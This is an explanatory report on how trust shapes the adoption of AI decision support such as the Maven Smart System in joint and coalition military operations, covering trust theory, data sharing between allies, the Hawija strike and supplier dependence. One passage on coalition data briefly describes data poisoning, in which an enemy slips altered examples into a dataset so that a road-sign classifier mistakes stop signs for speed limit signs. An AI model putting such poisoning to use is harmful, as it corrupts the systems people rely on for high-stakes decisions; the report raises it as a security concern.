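# Trust and the introduction of AI decision support in joint military operations

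## What is AI decision support in a joint operation, and who must trust whom?

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data, make forecasts or recommend options for a person who then decides. Armed forces use it mainly in headquarters, where it sorts sensor reports, marks possible targets and helps draft plans. A joint operation is one that two or more services of the same country carry out together, such as when an army corps calls on air force aircraft and navy missiles. Many joint operations are also coalition operations, which involve the forces of two or more countries, as in a NATO operation.

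In either setting, the decision-maker depends on many others, such as the service that owns the data, the staff officer who vouches for an analysis, and the company that wrote the software. Any of them can hold something back, and a tool that does well in tests can go unused as a result.

### From data to decision

Most headquarters decisions pass through the same five steps. Data arrive from sensors, units and partners. Staff officers interpret them. Advisers comment. A lawyer advises on whether a strike would be lawful, a logistician on whether there is enough ammunition, and a liaison officer on what an ally will accept. The commander decides, and units act. Their reports then become data for the next round.

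AI can be used at each step. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a military AI decision support system by six functions. It takes in data of all kinds, generates information for particular users, lets them build their own displays, automates some of the work of carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to existing military systems. Much of this happens before or after the commander's decision. For example, software lists the units that could hit a target and, once a human has approved, sends the order to the artillery. But *Beyond Targeting* also describes a hypothetical system that would advise a senior commander by pointing out unusual enemy behaviour, assessing the risk and suggesting a response.

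The joint air tasking cycle, through which US forces plan a day of air strikes, shows how many people a single decision involves. Planners must match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts and tankers. The cycle takes 72 hours from the first guidance to the first sortie. By one eyewitness account, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, lost patience with the wait.

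| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Product | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Air operations directive | Not examined |
| Target development | 60–36 | Prioritised target list | One shared database in place of spreadsheets and slides that differ between commands |
| Weapons and allocation | 48–18 | Master air attack plan | Gathering data on available weapons, crews and tankers; scheduling of the kind that parcel carriers use |
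| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Air tasking order and special instructions | Drafting; applying release rules to make versions for partner countries |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Sorties | Not examined; existing tools already help |
| Assessment | During and after | Damage and mission reports | Faster processing of reports |

The entries in the last column are mostly proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found several digital tools for parts of the cycle but none that managed all of it. They expected obtaining the necessary data to be harder than writing the software, because much of that data sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units, and getting at it means overcoming bureaucratic resistance.

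A purely joint operation runs under one government with one set of secrecy rules, but a coalition has several of each. Each country decides through its own foreign disclosure process which classified information the others may see, and each may attach national caveats, which are limits on how the coalition may use that country's forces or information. A target list that every American planner can open may therefore need a different version for each ally.

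### How Maven works

The best-known tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data integration company, then became the main industry partner. US forces in every combatant command now have licences, and NATO also uses the system. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published a detailed description in 2026, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It relies partly on Palantir's own documentation and demonstrations, so it is better evidence of the system's capabilities than of its performance.

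US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents with information on friendly forces and civilians. Before Maven, analysts carried results from one system to another, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that collecting the data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysis. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

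The user sees a map. Computer vision models search drone and satellite video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one, and human analysts review the labels. When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the screen compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect, all without leaving the system. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can help develop courses of action, which are possible plans for reaching an objective. A separate feature tracks foreign disclosure rules and sends releasable material to partner networks.

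A user who accepts the top-ranked pairing of an aircraft with a target also accepts the detection that classified the object as a target and the position reports that made the aircraft seem close. Few users could check all of that in the time they have.

### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters, developed its version of Maven. The corps used Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reported that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Writing about Maven often repeats this comparison. CSIS repeats the figure, as does Army Times' *This system may allow small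 Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

At face value, this measures labour, with about a hundredth of the staff producing the same output, but there are several reasons for caution.

- The 20 people worked in exercises and the 2,000 worked in a war.
- Probasco does not define "performance" and gives no error rate, so the comparison leaves open how often either cell picked a wrong target or missed a real one.
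- It is unclear who counts. At least 21 companies helped to build the system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises.
- Sensors, networks and weapons all changed in the two decades between the cells, and nobody has separated their contribution from that of AI.

Even the date is uncertain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the result in 2022, while CSIS ties it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

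The comparison makes it plausible that a small team with Maven can get through a very large amount of targeting work, but it doesn't show a lawyer or an ally whether the targets were the right ones. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* claims that new tools have cut the corps's targeting process from days to minutes, but that claim is also about speed and has the same limitation.

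Speed also affects how much people can check. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people split that work equally, each deciding alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can watch or control the other. A party needs to trust another only when it has something to lose.

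Trust resembles cooperation and predictability but is distinct from both. People cooperate with those they distrust if someone will punish cheating, and an allied officer may load data into a shared system only because their government ordered it. Predictability can also exist without trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Subordinates can predict the reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

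Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). A party can have one of these without the others. For example, an ally's intelligence service may be excellent at its work and still put its own country's interests first.

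This definition is an awkward fit for AI because it was meant for a party that seems to act of its own will, and software has no goodwill to offer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, therefore defines trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It replaces the qualities of character with three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Purpose takes the place of benevolence, so the goodwill in question is that of the designers.

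Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the advice. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An officer may trust a tool but have no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it anyway because the staff who used to do the job by hand have gone. User numbers are therefore a poor guide to trust. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Even if the estimate is right, those users have a reason to log in but may not trust the system.

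More trust is not always better. What matters is calibration, the match between trust and capability. Let T be a person's trust in a system and C the system's capability at the task, both on the same scale:

- T = C is calibrated trust;
- T > C is overtrust, which leads people to follow bad advice;
- T < C is distrust, which leads them to reject good advice.

No such common scale exists in practice, but the inequality shows that a headquarters can trust too much or too little. Lee and See add that people should trust particular functions rather than a whole system, and should adjust that trust when conditions change. Soldiers in XVIII Airborne Corps seem to have managed this. They noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could do so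 because they had direct access to the tool and to engineers. An officer in another headquarters who receives only the finished target list has no such access.

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 101 papers containing 127 eligible studies and sorted the influences on a person's trust in a machine into three layers. Dispositional trust is what people bring with them before they meet a particular system, and it varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with the system and, before that, from its reputation. All the studies were experiments in which people worked with an automated system themselves. The scheme is less useful for explaining the trust of an officer who never uses the tool and hears its advice from an ally,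 because reputation is about the only part that applies.

### Why misplaced trust matters more in some uses

In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Michael Mayer (2023) applies these ideas to military operations. Mayer works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and is not the Mayer cited for the 1995 definition. He divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that misplaced trust causes different kinds of harm in each.

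In data analysis, the AI is often so deeply embedded in a system that operators forget it is there. They tend to trust it from the start, and an error then distorts the picture everyone else is working from. Mayer suggests that the software should display its confidence level and the quality of its data, though he doubts that people in a hurry will look. In some cases a second sensor can provide a check.

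Autonomous systems, such as uncrewed aircraft and robotic vehicles, act in the physical world, so trust in them resembles trust in a teammate. Soldiers who trust such a machine too much may use it in situations it cannot handle, while those who trust it too little will do dangerous work themselves that they could have left to it. Mayer cites an Australian study that found deep scepticism of autonomous weapons among service members, so soldiers may well be suspicious at first. Training with the machine helps, since they can watch what it does.

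Decision support has the problems of both data analysis and autonomous systems, because a commander who plans with AI depends on the analysis underneath the plan and, increasingly, on the autonomous units that will carry it out. One bad recommendation can commit many units at once. Mayer worries most about escalation when decision times are too short for anyone to reconsider. He also cites research in which people supervising autonomous systems did better with a fuller understanding of the situation than with a set of options. This is evidence against any display that offers little more than a ranked list.

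On this view, the danger increases from data analysis to autonomous systems to decision support. This ordering is an argument about scale, and nobody has measured it. Maven also fits the ordering badly, because it analyses data when it labels a vehicle and supports decisions when it ranks the aircraft that could strike that vehicle. A false label can get the wrong people killed even if Maven ranks the aircraft well. Mayer concedes that the categories overlap, and his point that each layer of trust depends on the one below is probably more useful than the ordering.

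### Who must trust whom

Four relations matter when a headquarters introduces such a tool.

The oldest trust relationship is between commander and adviser. Commanders can rarely repeat an adviser's analysis, so they judge the adviser's competence, honesty and whose interests the adviser has at heart. AI complicates this because advisers who pass on a machine's output are vouching for something they may not be able to explain either. If the advice turns out wrong, the adviser loses credibility with the commander.

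Partners must trust each other enough to share data and to act on what the other sends. This is hard even within one country. When Project Maven turned from intelligence analysis towards artillery, money that intelligence officials had planned to spend was redirected too, and Probasco heard of friction between the two communities. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that restrictive data rules and duplicated work were holding back the Pentagon's plan to connect the command systems of all its services. Between countries, secrecy makes sharing harder still. Maven can limit what each user sees by role or clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, but a government must first decide how far to trust its allies.

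Most of the experiments study a person's trust in the machine, which in a coalition differs from member to member. Mayer expects trouble when some countries' forces have long practice with AI and a realistic sense of its faults while others do not. He also warns that well-calibrated trust may not transfer between people from different cultures. Given the same recommendation, one officer may act on it while another asks for a second source.

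Finally, users depend on suppliers. Contractors on Maven told Probasco that some government staff had looked down on them as "just contractors", and one soldier initially said the technology did not work. Months of exercises with engineers and soldiers side by side improved matters. But good working relations offer little protection against a dispute between the supplier's leadership and the government. Anthropic's model Claude had powered Maven's language functions. In 2026 the company refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" and removed its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. According to CSIS, the dispute was about what the military could do with the model, not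 how well it worked. Staff officers who had learned when to believe Claude and when to check it would have to learn this again for its replacement.

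## How does distrust between nations limit the tools they can share?

Distrust between countries weakens a shared AI tool in stages. A government that worries about what an ally might do with its data withholds some of it, so the system has less to work from. Allies who receive the output cannot see the missing data or, usually, the inside of the model, so they have little basis for judging the result. Because each government remains answerable for what its own forces do, it protects itself by placing caveats on how they are used or by declining to take part in a particular strike. Even when every member has the tool, a coalition may do its most sensitive work without it.

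A coalition commander cannot order a member government to share data. The military services of a single country also hoard data, but they answer to a common superior who can order them to share it.

### Withholding data, and refusing it

Governments have long limited the risk of sharing intelligence by giving allies finished products, such as a briefing or a written assessment, and withholding how they obtained the information. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues that AI upsets this compromise because developers may need raw data, and far more of it, to train and run a model. Raw images and intercepts contain technical details that can reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot detect.

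During the Vietnam War, American officials were wary of sharing intelligence with South Vietnam. They feared that communist sympathisers in its services would pass the intelligence to the North, and that shared reports would reveal American plans that did not suit the South's government. More recently, Lin-Greenberg notes, Turkey may have used intelligence from the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in northern Syria.

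Fusing data makes the problem worse. Suppose a warning combines a satellite image that its owner will release to all 32 NATO members, an intercept that its owner will release to five of them, and an agent's report that may go to three of those five. The combined warning can go to three countries. In general, if input *i* may go to a set of countries Rᵢ, the product may go only to the countries that appear in every set:

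R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Fusion is useful because it combines many sources, but each added source can shrink the audience allowed to see the result and can never enlarge it. An officer can sometimes remove the sensitive source and release a vaguer version more widely, but the wider audience then has less detail to check.

A country may also refuse an ally's data. An enemy can "poison" a dataset by slipping false or altered examples into it. In one experiment that Lin-Greenberg cites, researchers used this method to make a road-sign classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Some allies defend their networks less well than others, and an enemy will look for the weakest. A government therefore has reason to keep a less careful ally's data out of any model it relies on for targeting.

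### Judging somebody else's model

Even well-supplied AI systems can give a commander contradictory reports. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, the British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, asked an audience to imagine two member countries that had each trained a national model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities, and then sent a NATO commander reports that contradicted each other. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Lynch said that allies used to ask only who could share what, but must now also ask "whose model produced it, on what training data, with what documented assumptions".

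Lynch wants common standards for documenting models and agreement on how much confidence is enough to act on. Such agreement is difficult because models with the same confidence score can differ in accuracy. Suppose two countries' models each attach 90 percent confidence to a report, but at that level one is right nine times in ten and the other only seven. A commander who acts on every such report will be wrong three times as often with the weaker model. Detecting this difference requires a common set of test images, which somebody has to contribute. Until then, a commander will probably side with the country that has the better reputation, though that reputation is little evidence of its model's accuracy.

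National caveats then limit what the commander can do with the answer. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn (September 2026), reports that staffs have tracked these limits in "enormous spreadsheets".

### Hawija: a strike on borrowed intelligence

A Dutch air strike in 2015 shows what can happen when a country acts on information it cannot check. On 2 June, Dutch F-16s bombed a suspected car-bomb factory in Hawija, an Iraqi town that Islamic State held. The strike, which did not involve AI, killed at least 70 civilians.

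In January 2025 the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) received the report of a commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) summarises what the commission found about dependence on the United States:

- The Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target.
- They had no means of verifying the American information.
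- No Dutch military lawyer was present to advise the "red card holder", the official who could veto Dutch participation in a strike.

The United States and its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) chose and developed the targets, then passed them to other countries to bomb. The Dutch armed forces had foreseen this problem and written doctrine for it in late 2014, but changed nothing in practice.

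So the Netherlands kept a formal veto without the staff to use it well. But missing information was only part of the failure. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documents the Dutch authorities later declassified show that the red card holder knew before the strike that the damage could exceed the official estimate. At least one other ally had refused the mission. After new footage emerged in 2025, the commission (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija) stood by its main conclusion that the Dutch lacked intelligence and knowingly took risks. A better data feed might have helped, but someone still had to act on the existing doubts.

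Information also flowed badly in the other direction. On the morning after the strike, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian harm, having seen no "hard evidence". The Americans were then starting an assessment in which they would judge such harm plausible. Journalists established four years later that the Dutch had dropped the bombs. The ministry had said that its film of the aftermath no longer existed, but it turned up at a military base in March 2025 and clearly showed the destruction. When a coalition records its mistakes this poorly, it lacks good evidence for judging how reliable any source is, whether human or machine.

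The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted all the commission's recommendations. The Netherlands will now seek letters of intent, with terms on reporting civilian casualties, from its usual partners before an operation. Brekelmans also conceded that countries outside the Five Eyes will probably keep relying on others for intelligence. In a later inquiry, which Just Security also describes, Dutch defence ministry staff asked planners to consider the risk that remains when partners supply the intelligence, and the time between the last update and the strike.

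If AI had been involved, the Dutch would have had to judge an American model as well as American analysts and sources. As a technical remedy, Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a form of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Allies could feed sensitive data into a system at a shared intelligence centre and receive possible targets in return, without seeing one another's sources. This would give governments less reason to withhold data. But the country that drops the bomb might end up in the same position as the Dutch, with a target and no evidence for it, unless the allies also agreed on a way to test the result.

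### Four ways AI could help a coalition

CSET examines four uses of AI decision support in coalitions, with Maven as the running example, and finds advantages in all of them. In each case, though, the software speeds up work whose first or last step is getting a government's permission.

A shared operating picture is a common display of where friendly and enemy forces are. AI can assemble it faster and more reliably than staff can by hand, but it can't supply what a member withholds. If a valley looks empty on the display, users can't tell whether it has no enemy, has no sensor, or holds an enemy that one ally has seen but not reported. Lynch said that even commercial satellite data, which anyone can buy, enters NATO's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds", because the alliance lacks the contracts, classification guides and release rules for anything better.

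In targeting, AI decision support could put the relevant information in one place, so that planners no longer have to search a spreadsheet. They could see the evidence for a target, the available aircraft and the caveats, or restrictions on use, set by the countries that own them. Planners could then avoid offering a mission to a country that has already ruled it out. But caveats are political decisions, and faster software would not affect whether a parliament relaxes them. Some governments may accept AI only for certain tasks. A 2019 agreement between the United States and Singapore, for example, directed their joint work towards humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.

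Maven already tracks release rules. Such software can work out R in the formula above in moments, even when the guidance is long and complicated, but only the owner of the data can add a country to any Rᵢ. Foreign disclosure officers also have a stronger incentive to withhold than to release. A secret released by mistake cannot be taken back and may end the officer's career, whereas an ally may never know that something useful was withheld. An officer who must sign off each suggestion may well keep refusing borderline cases, in which case the queue will shorten less than expected from the demonstration.

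**Translation.** Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field, and real-time translation could prevent some of them. Allied governments must first approve the system for classified conversations, and someone must clear a secret document for release before an ally can use a translation of it. Translation still seems the least political of the four uses, since allied soldiers who need to understand each other have usually already decided to cooperate.

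### Are the obstacles really political?

CSET concludes that the main obstacles to such sharing are political or bureaucratic. The best support for that view may be a 1946 agreement in which, as Lin-Greenberg recounts, Britain and the United States promised to give each other all their raw intercepts "continuously, currently, and without request". They wrote a technical appendix to make it work, and because both governments wanted to share, they managed it with 1940s equipment. When the Dutch, who were outside that circle, flew to Hawija seventy years later, they had far better equipment but no access to the underlying intelligence.

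Security accreditation can take 18 months on American networks, but NATO's Maven received full approval in a year. The software is similar, so the approving bodies probably account for much of the difference, though the networks also differ. Lynch said the path to a shared advantage runs "primarily through governance, not necessarily through additional capability". He works on intelligence policy, so that emphasis is unsurprising, but the Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) also holds that NATO's core challenge is not a shortage of sensing capacity.

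Even if every ally agreed to share everything, engineers would still need years to make their systems work together. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* puts interoperability first among three practical roadblocks. The US military has this problem even within its own forces. Lin-Greenberg describes American drone video that sat on separate networks in different formats, and sensor data that contractors treated as their property until they agreed to unlock it.

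CSET's example, Maven, is a mature product with a rich customer, and most of its basic engineering problems have been solved. Someone who studied a small ally's attempt to build its own system would probably report more technical problems.

Technical and political obstacles also overlap. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) recalls that NATO members have bought incompatible radios and fuel nozzles. These technical faults result from nations buying equipment separately. A political objection can also have a technical cause, as when a government withholds data because an ally's network is insecure.

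CSET's finding seems right for disclosure, caveats and access to data, where the tools already exist but permission is missing. It fits Lynch's two contradictory models less well. Governments could settle every policy question and still not know which model to trust, because that depends on how each performs under the conditions at hand.

### What Lin-Greenberg expected, and what happened

In 2020, five years before NATO bought Maven, Lin-Greenberg argued more broadly that AI magnifies two old weaknesses of alliances: their forces have trouble operating together, and their governments decide slowly.

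The first worry about burden-sharing was that rich countries with strong technology sectors would acquire military AI and others would not, so the countries that had it would do more of the fighting and resent it. The precedent was the Kosovo war of 1999, when many NATO members had few precision-guided bombs or little training in using them, and a handful of countries flew most of the campaign.

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, calls AI adoption across European NATO countries uneven, and Lynch said that some members are only beginning to ask basic questions about AI while the United States already uses it to process imagery. But a country can use AI that it did not build. Nine NATO nations were already using Maven by April 2025, according to a NATO representative quoted by Janes (2025). In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows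 AI changing how coalitions fight*, an adviser to Latvia's prime minister even argues that modern technology can give small states "asymmetric advantages". Lin-Greenberg's division between haves and have-nots has thus partly become one between countries that supply the technology and countries that depend on them.

The prediction about data and standards has held up better. Lynch's 2026 complaints closely match those in the 2020 article, although NATO has long experience of writing standards for everything from air defence to data formats. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, suggests more hopefully in The Strategist that AI could eventually translate between national standards, so that allies would need fewer common ones. That is plausible for formats and procedures, where a correct translation exists, but it would not help with secrecy rules, because translating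 a rule against releasing information does not permit its release.

Lin-Greenberg's second worry was that AI could leave allied governments too little time to bargain over decisions. If AI detects an enemy's mobile missiles leaving their base, ministers with different views may have only minutes to agree before the launchers disperse. This remains a prediction, but Hawija gives some reason to take it seriously. The coalition had selected that target in advance, so an ally with doubts had time to refuse, and one did. Allies would have much less time to refuse a fleeting target.

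Uneven trust in AI could slow decisions further. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 Ipsos survey in which people in various countries responded to the statement "I trust artificial intelligence".

| Country | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Japan | 13% |
| South Korea | 17% |
| Canada | 21% |
| United States | 25% |
| Spain | 34% |
| Poland | 40% |
| Turkey | 43% |

Scores vary widely within NATO, but they are a weak guide to what officers will do. They are old, they describe the general public, and the survey statement doesn't specify a system or task. The United States, which leads the alliance in military AI, scored below Spain, Poland and Turkey. A more specific survey may matter more, because governments have to win elections. In that survey, 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Decision support differs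 from an autonomous weapon, but voters may not distinguish between the two, and Germany and South Korea both host large American forces.

The article also warned that enemies would use AI to forge orders from allied commanders or insults from allied leaders. Multinational staffs are vulnerable because many of their members have not worked together before and do not know each other's procedures. An officer who is unsure whether a partner's message is genuine will be slower to act on it, even when it is.

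Lin-Greenberg expected these problems to be worst in loose coalitions without treaties or permanent institutions. NATO has both, along with some 2,000 standards, so its quick adoption of Maven offers little reassurance that the next loose coalition, like the one that bombed Hawija, will avoid these problems.

### Suppliers and "sovereign AI"

An ally that adopts an American tool has to trust both the company that makes it and the government that regulates that company. CSET reports a political backlash in allied countries against deals with American vendors, including Palantir. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes one critic who asked whether to adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions, and notes that Palantir's contract with Britain's health service is under government review over privacy. Colonel David, the officer in charge of NATO's Maven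 programme, replied that the media were "painting a negative picture" and that the platform gives the alliance its most advanced means of controlling who can see what. That control addresses fears of leaks but does less to address objections to Palantir itself.

The American government's break with Anthropic raised a different fear, that allies could lose access to a tool they rely on. A Pentagon letter reached the company on 4 March 2026. Rozouvan and Barton (2026) report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that by 20 March a Marine colonel had confirmed that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven. An ally that relied on the same model would have had no say in the decision. CSET says the episode has deepened doubts about the reliability of American suppliers when allies are also less certain of American support in general.

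According to ICDS, the United States and its European allies also disagree over principles. European governments had assumed that American policy on military AI would follow the rules for responsible use that NATO members broadly shared, and that weapons they bought from the United States would comply. The second Trump administration has prioritized speed and rejected many regulatory limits. ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, including the most advanced models, without the United States, and calls for an entire European AI industry to make this possible.

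People who demand "sovereign AI" use the term for quite different things. For NATO it seems to mean ownership and location, while ICDS means something far more ambitious and expensive. Colonel David describes the alliance's Maven as "sovereign-owned with NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres", in a post that Janes quotes, and the system can run models from France's Mistral as well as America's Meta. The Danish company Systematic says NATO can also run its rival product on NATO's own infrastructure. Local servers make it harder for outsiders to read the data, and a choice of models makes losing any one of them less disruptive. But NATO still needs Palantir to maintain the platform, and hosting a model in a Belgian data centre does not enable an ally to inspect it.

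So far, there has been little movement towards independence in practice. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with help from OpenAI in November 2026, the month ICDS published its brief.

The main objection to sovereign AI is that separate national systems will make it harder for allies to fight together. CSET warns that they may complicate future allied operations, and Lynch's two contradictory reports came from such systems. NATO's incompatible radios are a discouraging precedent. Thirty-two national models would also need thirty-two sets of documentation and tests, and small countries could not afford good ones.

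The strength of this reply depends on what the allies need to have in common. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports that Lynch called for one common AI model and interface across NATO, which would leave little room for national models. Breaking Defense, however, quotes Lynch as asking for "common AI model documentation" and common interfaces. The direct quotation is probably more reliable, and it describes a much easier compromise, in which each country may keep its own model if it tells the others how it made the model and delivers results in a form they can use.

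A second model can also be useful because it may disagree with the first. If two countries build their systems separately, from different data, a contradiction between them shows that at least one is wrong. With a single shared model, every ally would make the same mistake and nobody would notice. The benefit disappears if both models learned from the same American data, and a national copy of the software does not supply independent data. The Netherlands had no data of its own on Hawija, so a Dutch targeting system would have had nothing to compare with the American file. A cheaper measure than a sovereign platform improved the Dutch position in the months after the strike. According to Just Security, the Dutch put the right people in the right headquarters.

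## How does a partner's trust in a human adviser carry over to a machine?

An officer posted to a partner's headquarters has to get results by persuasion. If that officer brings a recommendation from an AI system, the partner usually cannot inspect the system and judges the recommendation largely by the person who delivers it. Experiments suggest that trust in a person carries over to a machine, and one found that distrust carries over more easily. But those experiments used small teams with a shared task, whereas an adviser and a partner often want different things.

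### Advising without command

The US Army sent improvised teams to advise foreign forces until 2017, when it created permanent units for the job, called security force assistance brigades. Matisek, Messenger and Belohlavek, three lieutenant colonels writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, explain that advisers live alongside a partner's unit for long enough to learn whether a battalion that looks ready on paper has capable leaders, enough supplies and the ability to recover from losses. The advisers tell American commanders what the partner can do, and they help the partner call on American firepower. They also do humbler work, such as teaching an officer to track fuel in a spreadsheet.

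The article opposed cuts to the brigades, and two of its authors had served in one. Its figures mostly measure activity, such as the more than ninety observations one team sent back from Africa in twenty-five weeks. That count doesn't show whether the partners fought better or trusted the Americans more. The Army went ahead with the cuts. According to Nieberg (2026), in *Why the Army only has one Security Force Assistance Brigade left*, the remaining brigade trains allies in the Pacific. Myers (2026), in *The Army's only remaining SFAB helped broker a ceasefire in southeast Asia*, shows that its work can extend well beyond training. The Army now has fewer specialists who could introduce AI tools to partners, although it has more of these tools to introduce.

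Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Stumpf's *What I Learned from Being a Planner in an Advisory Command* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) draws on his service in 2023 in the Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, the American headquarters that coordinated training and equipment for Ukraine's forces and advised their commanders. A normal staff has one section to study the enemy and another to assess its own side, but nobody had the job of studying the partner. Information about the Ukrainians was often harder to get than information about the Russians, and Ukrainian reports on sensitive subjects such as casualties were sometimes inaccurate.

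Stumpf's headquarters formed a temporary team from its intelligence, operations and planning staffs, and used old planning figures for Soviet forces as a first estimate of what Ukrainian units could do. The team spent at least half of its planning time understanding the situation, compared with the usual 30 to 50 percent. Officers who knew the region explained that Ukrainian units are centered on their commanders, so the Americans put more effort into meetings between commanders than into meetings between staffs.

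The 2023 Ukrainian offensive surprised many Western observers. The Ukrainians had Western equipment but seemed reluctant to try to breach the Russian lines when they might lose up to half of the attacking force. Stumpf wonders whether they were short of recruits or doubted the equipment, and admits that the planners could check their analysis only in hindsight. Planners risk mirror imaging, which means assuming that a partner thinks and fights as their own side does.

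An AI planning tool could easily make the same mistake if its figures for acceptable losses came from American doctrine. It might rank a breach first because a breach gains the most ground, though the partner would never attempt one. An adviser who knows the partner could catch this without understanding the software.

### Coordinates without sources

In 2022, American officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, asked Ukrainian gunners to fire at locations without explaining how they had found the targets, according to *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study of intelligence sharing (Jones, 2026). The Americans came from XVIII Airborne Corps, the headquarters that developed its own version of Maven, and worked with allied and Ukrainian officers in a group code-named Task Force Dragon. From May, the group sent Ukraine each target's coordinates and priority level but withheld its sources and methods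 so that Russia could not discover them.

The Ukrainians asked why they should trust the process. The Ukrainian general Zabrodskyi recalled that Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, the corps commander, replied, "Just trust that when you shoot, it will hit it." This was a personal guarantee that the Ukrainians could soon check. The group tested the process on a single stationary target. Shortly afterwards the Ukrainians used its data to destroy several targets in one battle, and both partners then worked faster.

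That summer Ukraine began to share detailed plans. It had held them back for fear that the Americans would see its limitations and lose interest in supporting it. The Americans answered with advice and more detailed data on Russian weaknesses, and Jones sees a new level of trust in the exchange. Need probably explains some of Ukraine's openness too. Ukraine wanted help with a counteroffensive, and the American rocket launchers came with American advice on where to put them and when to fire. Its officers had reason to rely on the coordinates whatever they thought of the source. Much of this account comes from one New York Times investigation rather than several independent sources.

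The Americans also had to trust the Ukrainians with shared information. In April 2022, during a routine call, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the Russian cruiser Moskva. Ukraine then sank it without telling the Americans of any plan to do so. American officials were angry and alarmed, but they kept sharing information about Russian ships.

The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024) reports that the Americans fed Project Maven, an AI system, with data from sources including satellites and Russian soldiers' Instagram posts. Donahue said of the war that "this became our laboratory". A Ukrainian officer who saw only coordinates and a priority could not tell whether an analyst or an algorithm had found the target, so Donahue's guarantee had to cover both.

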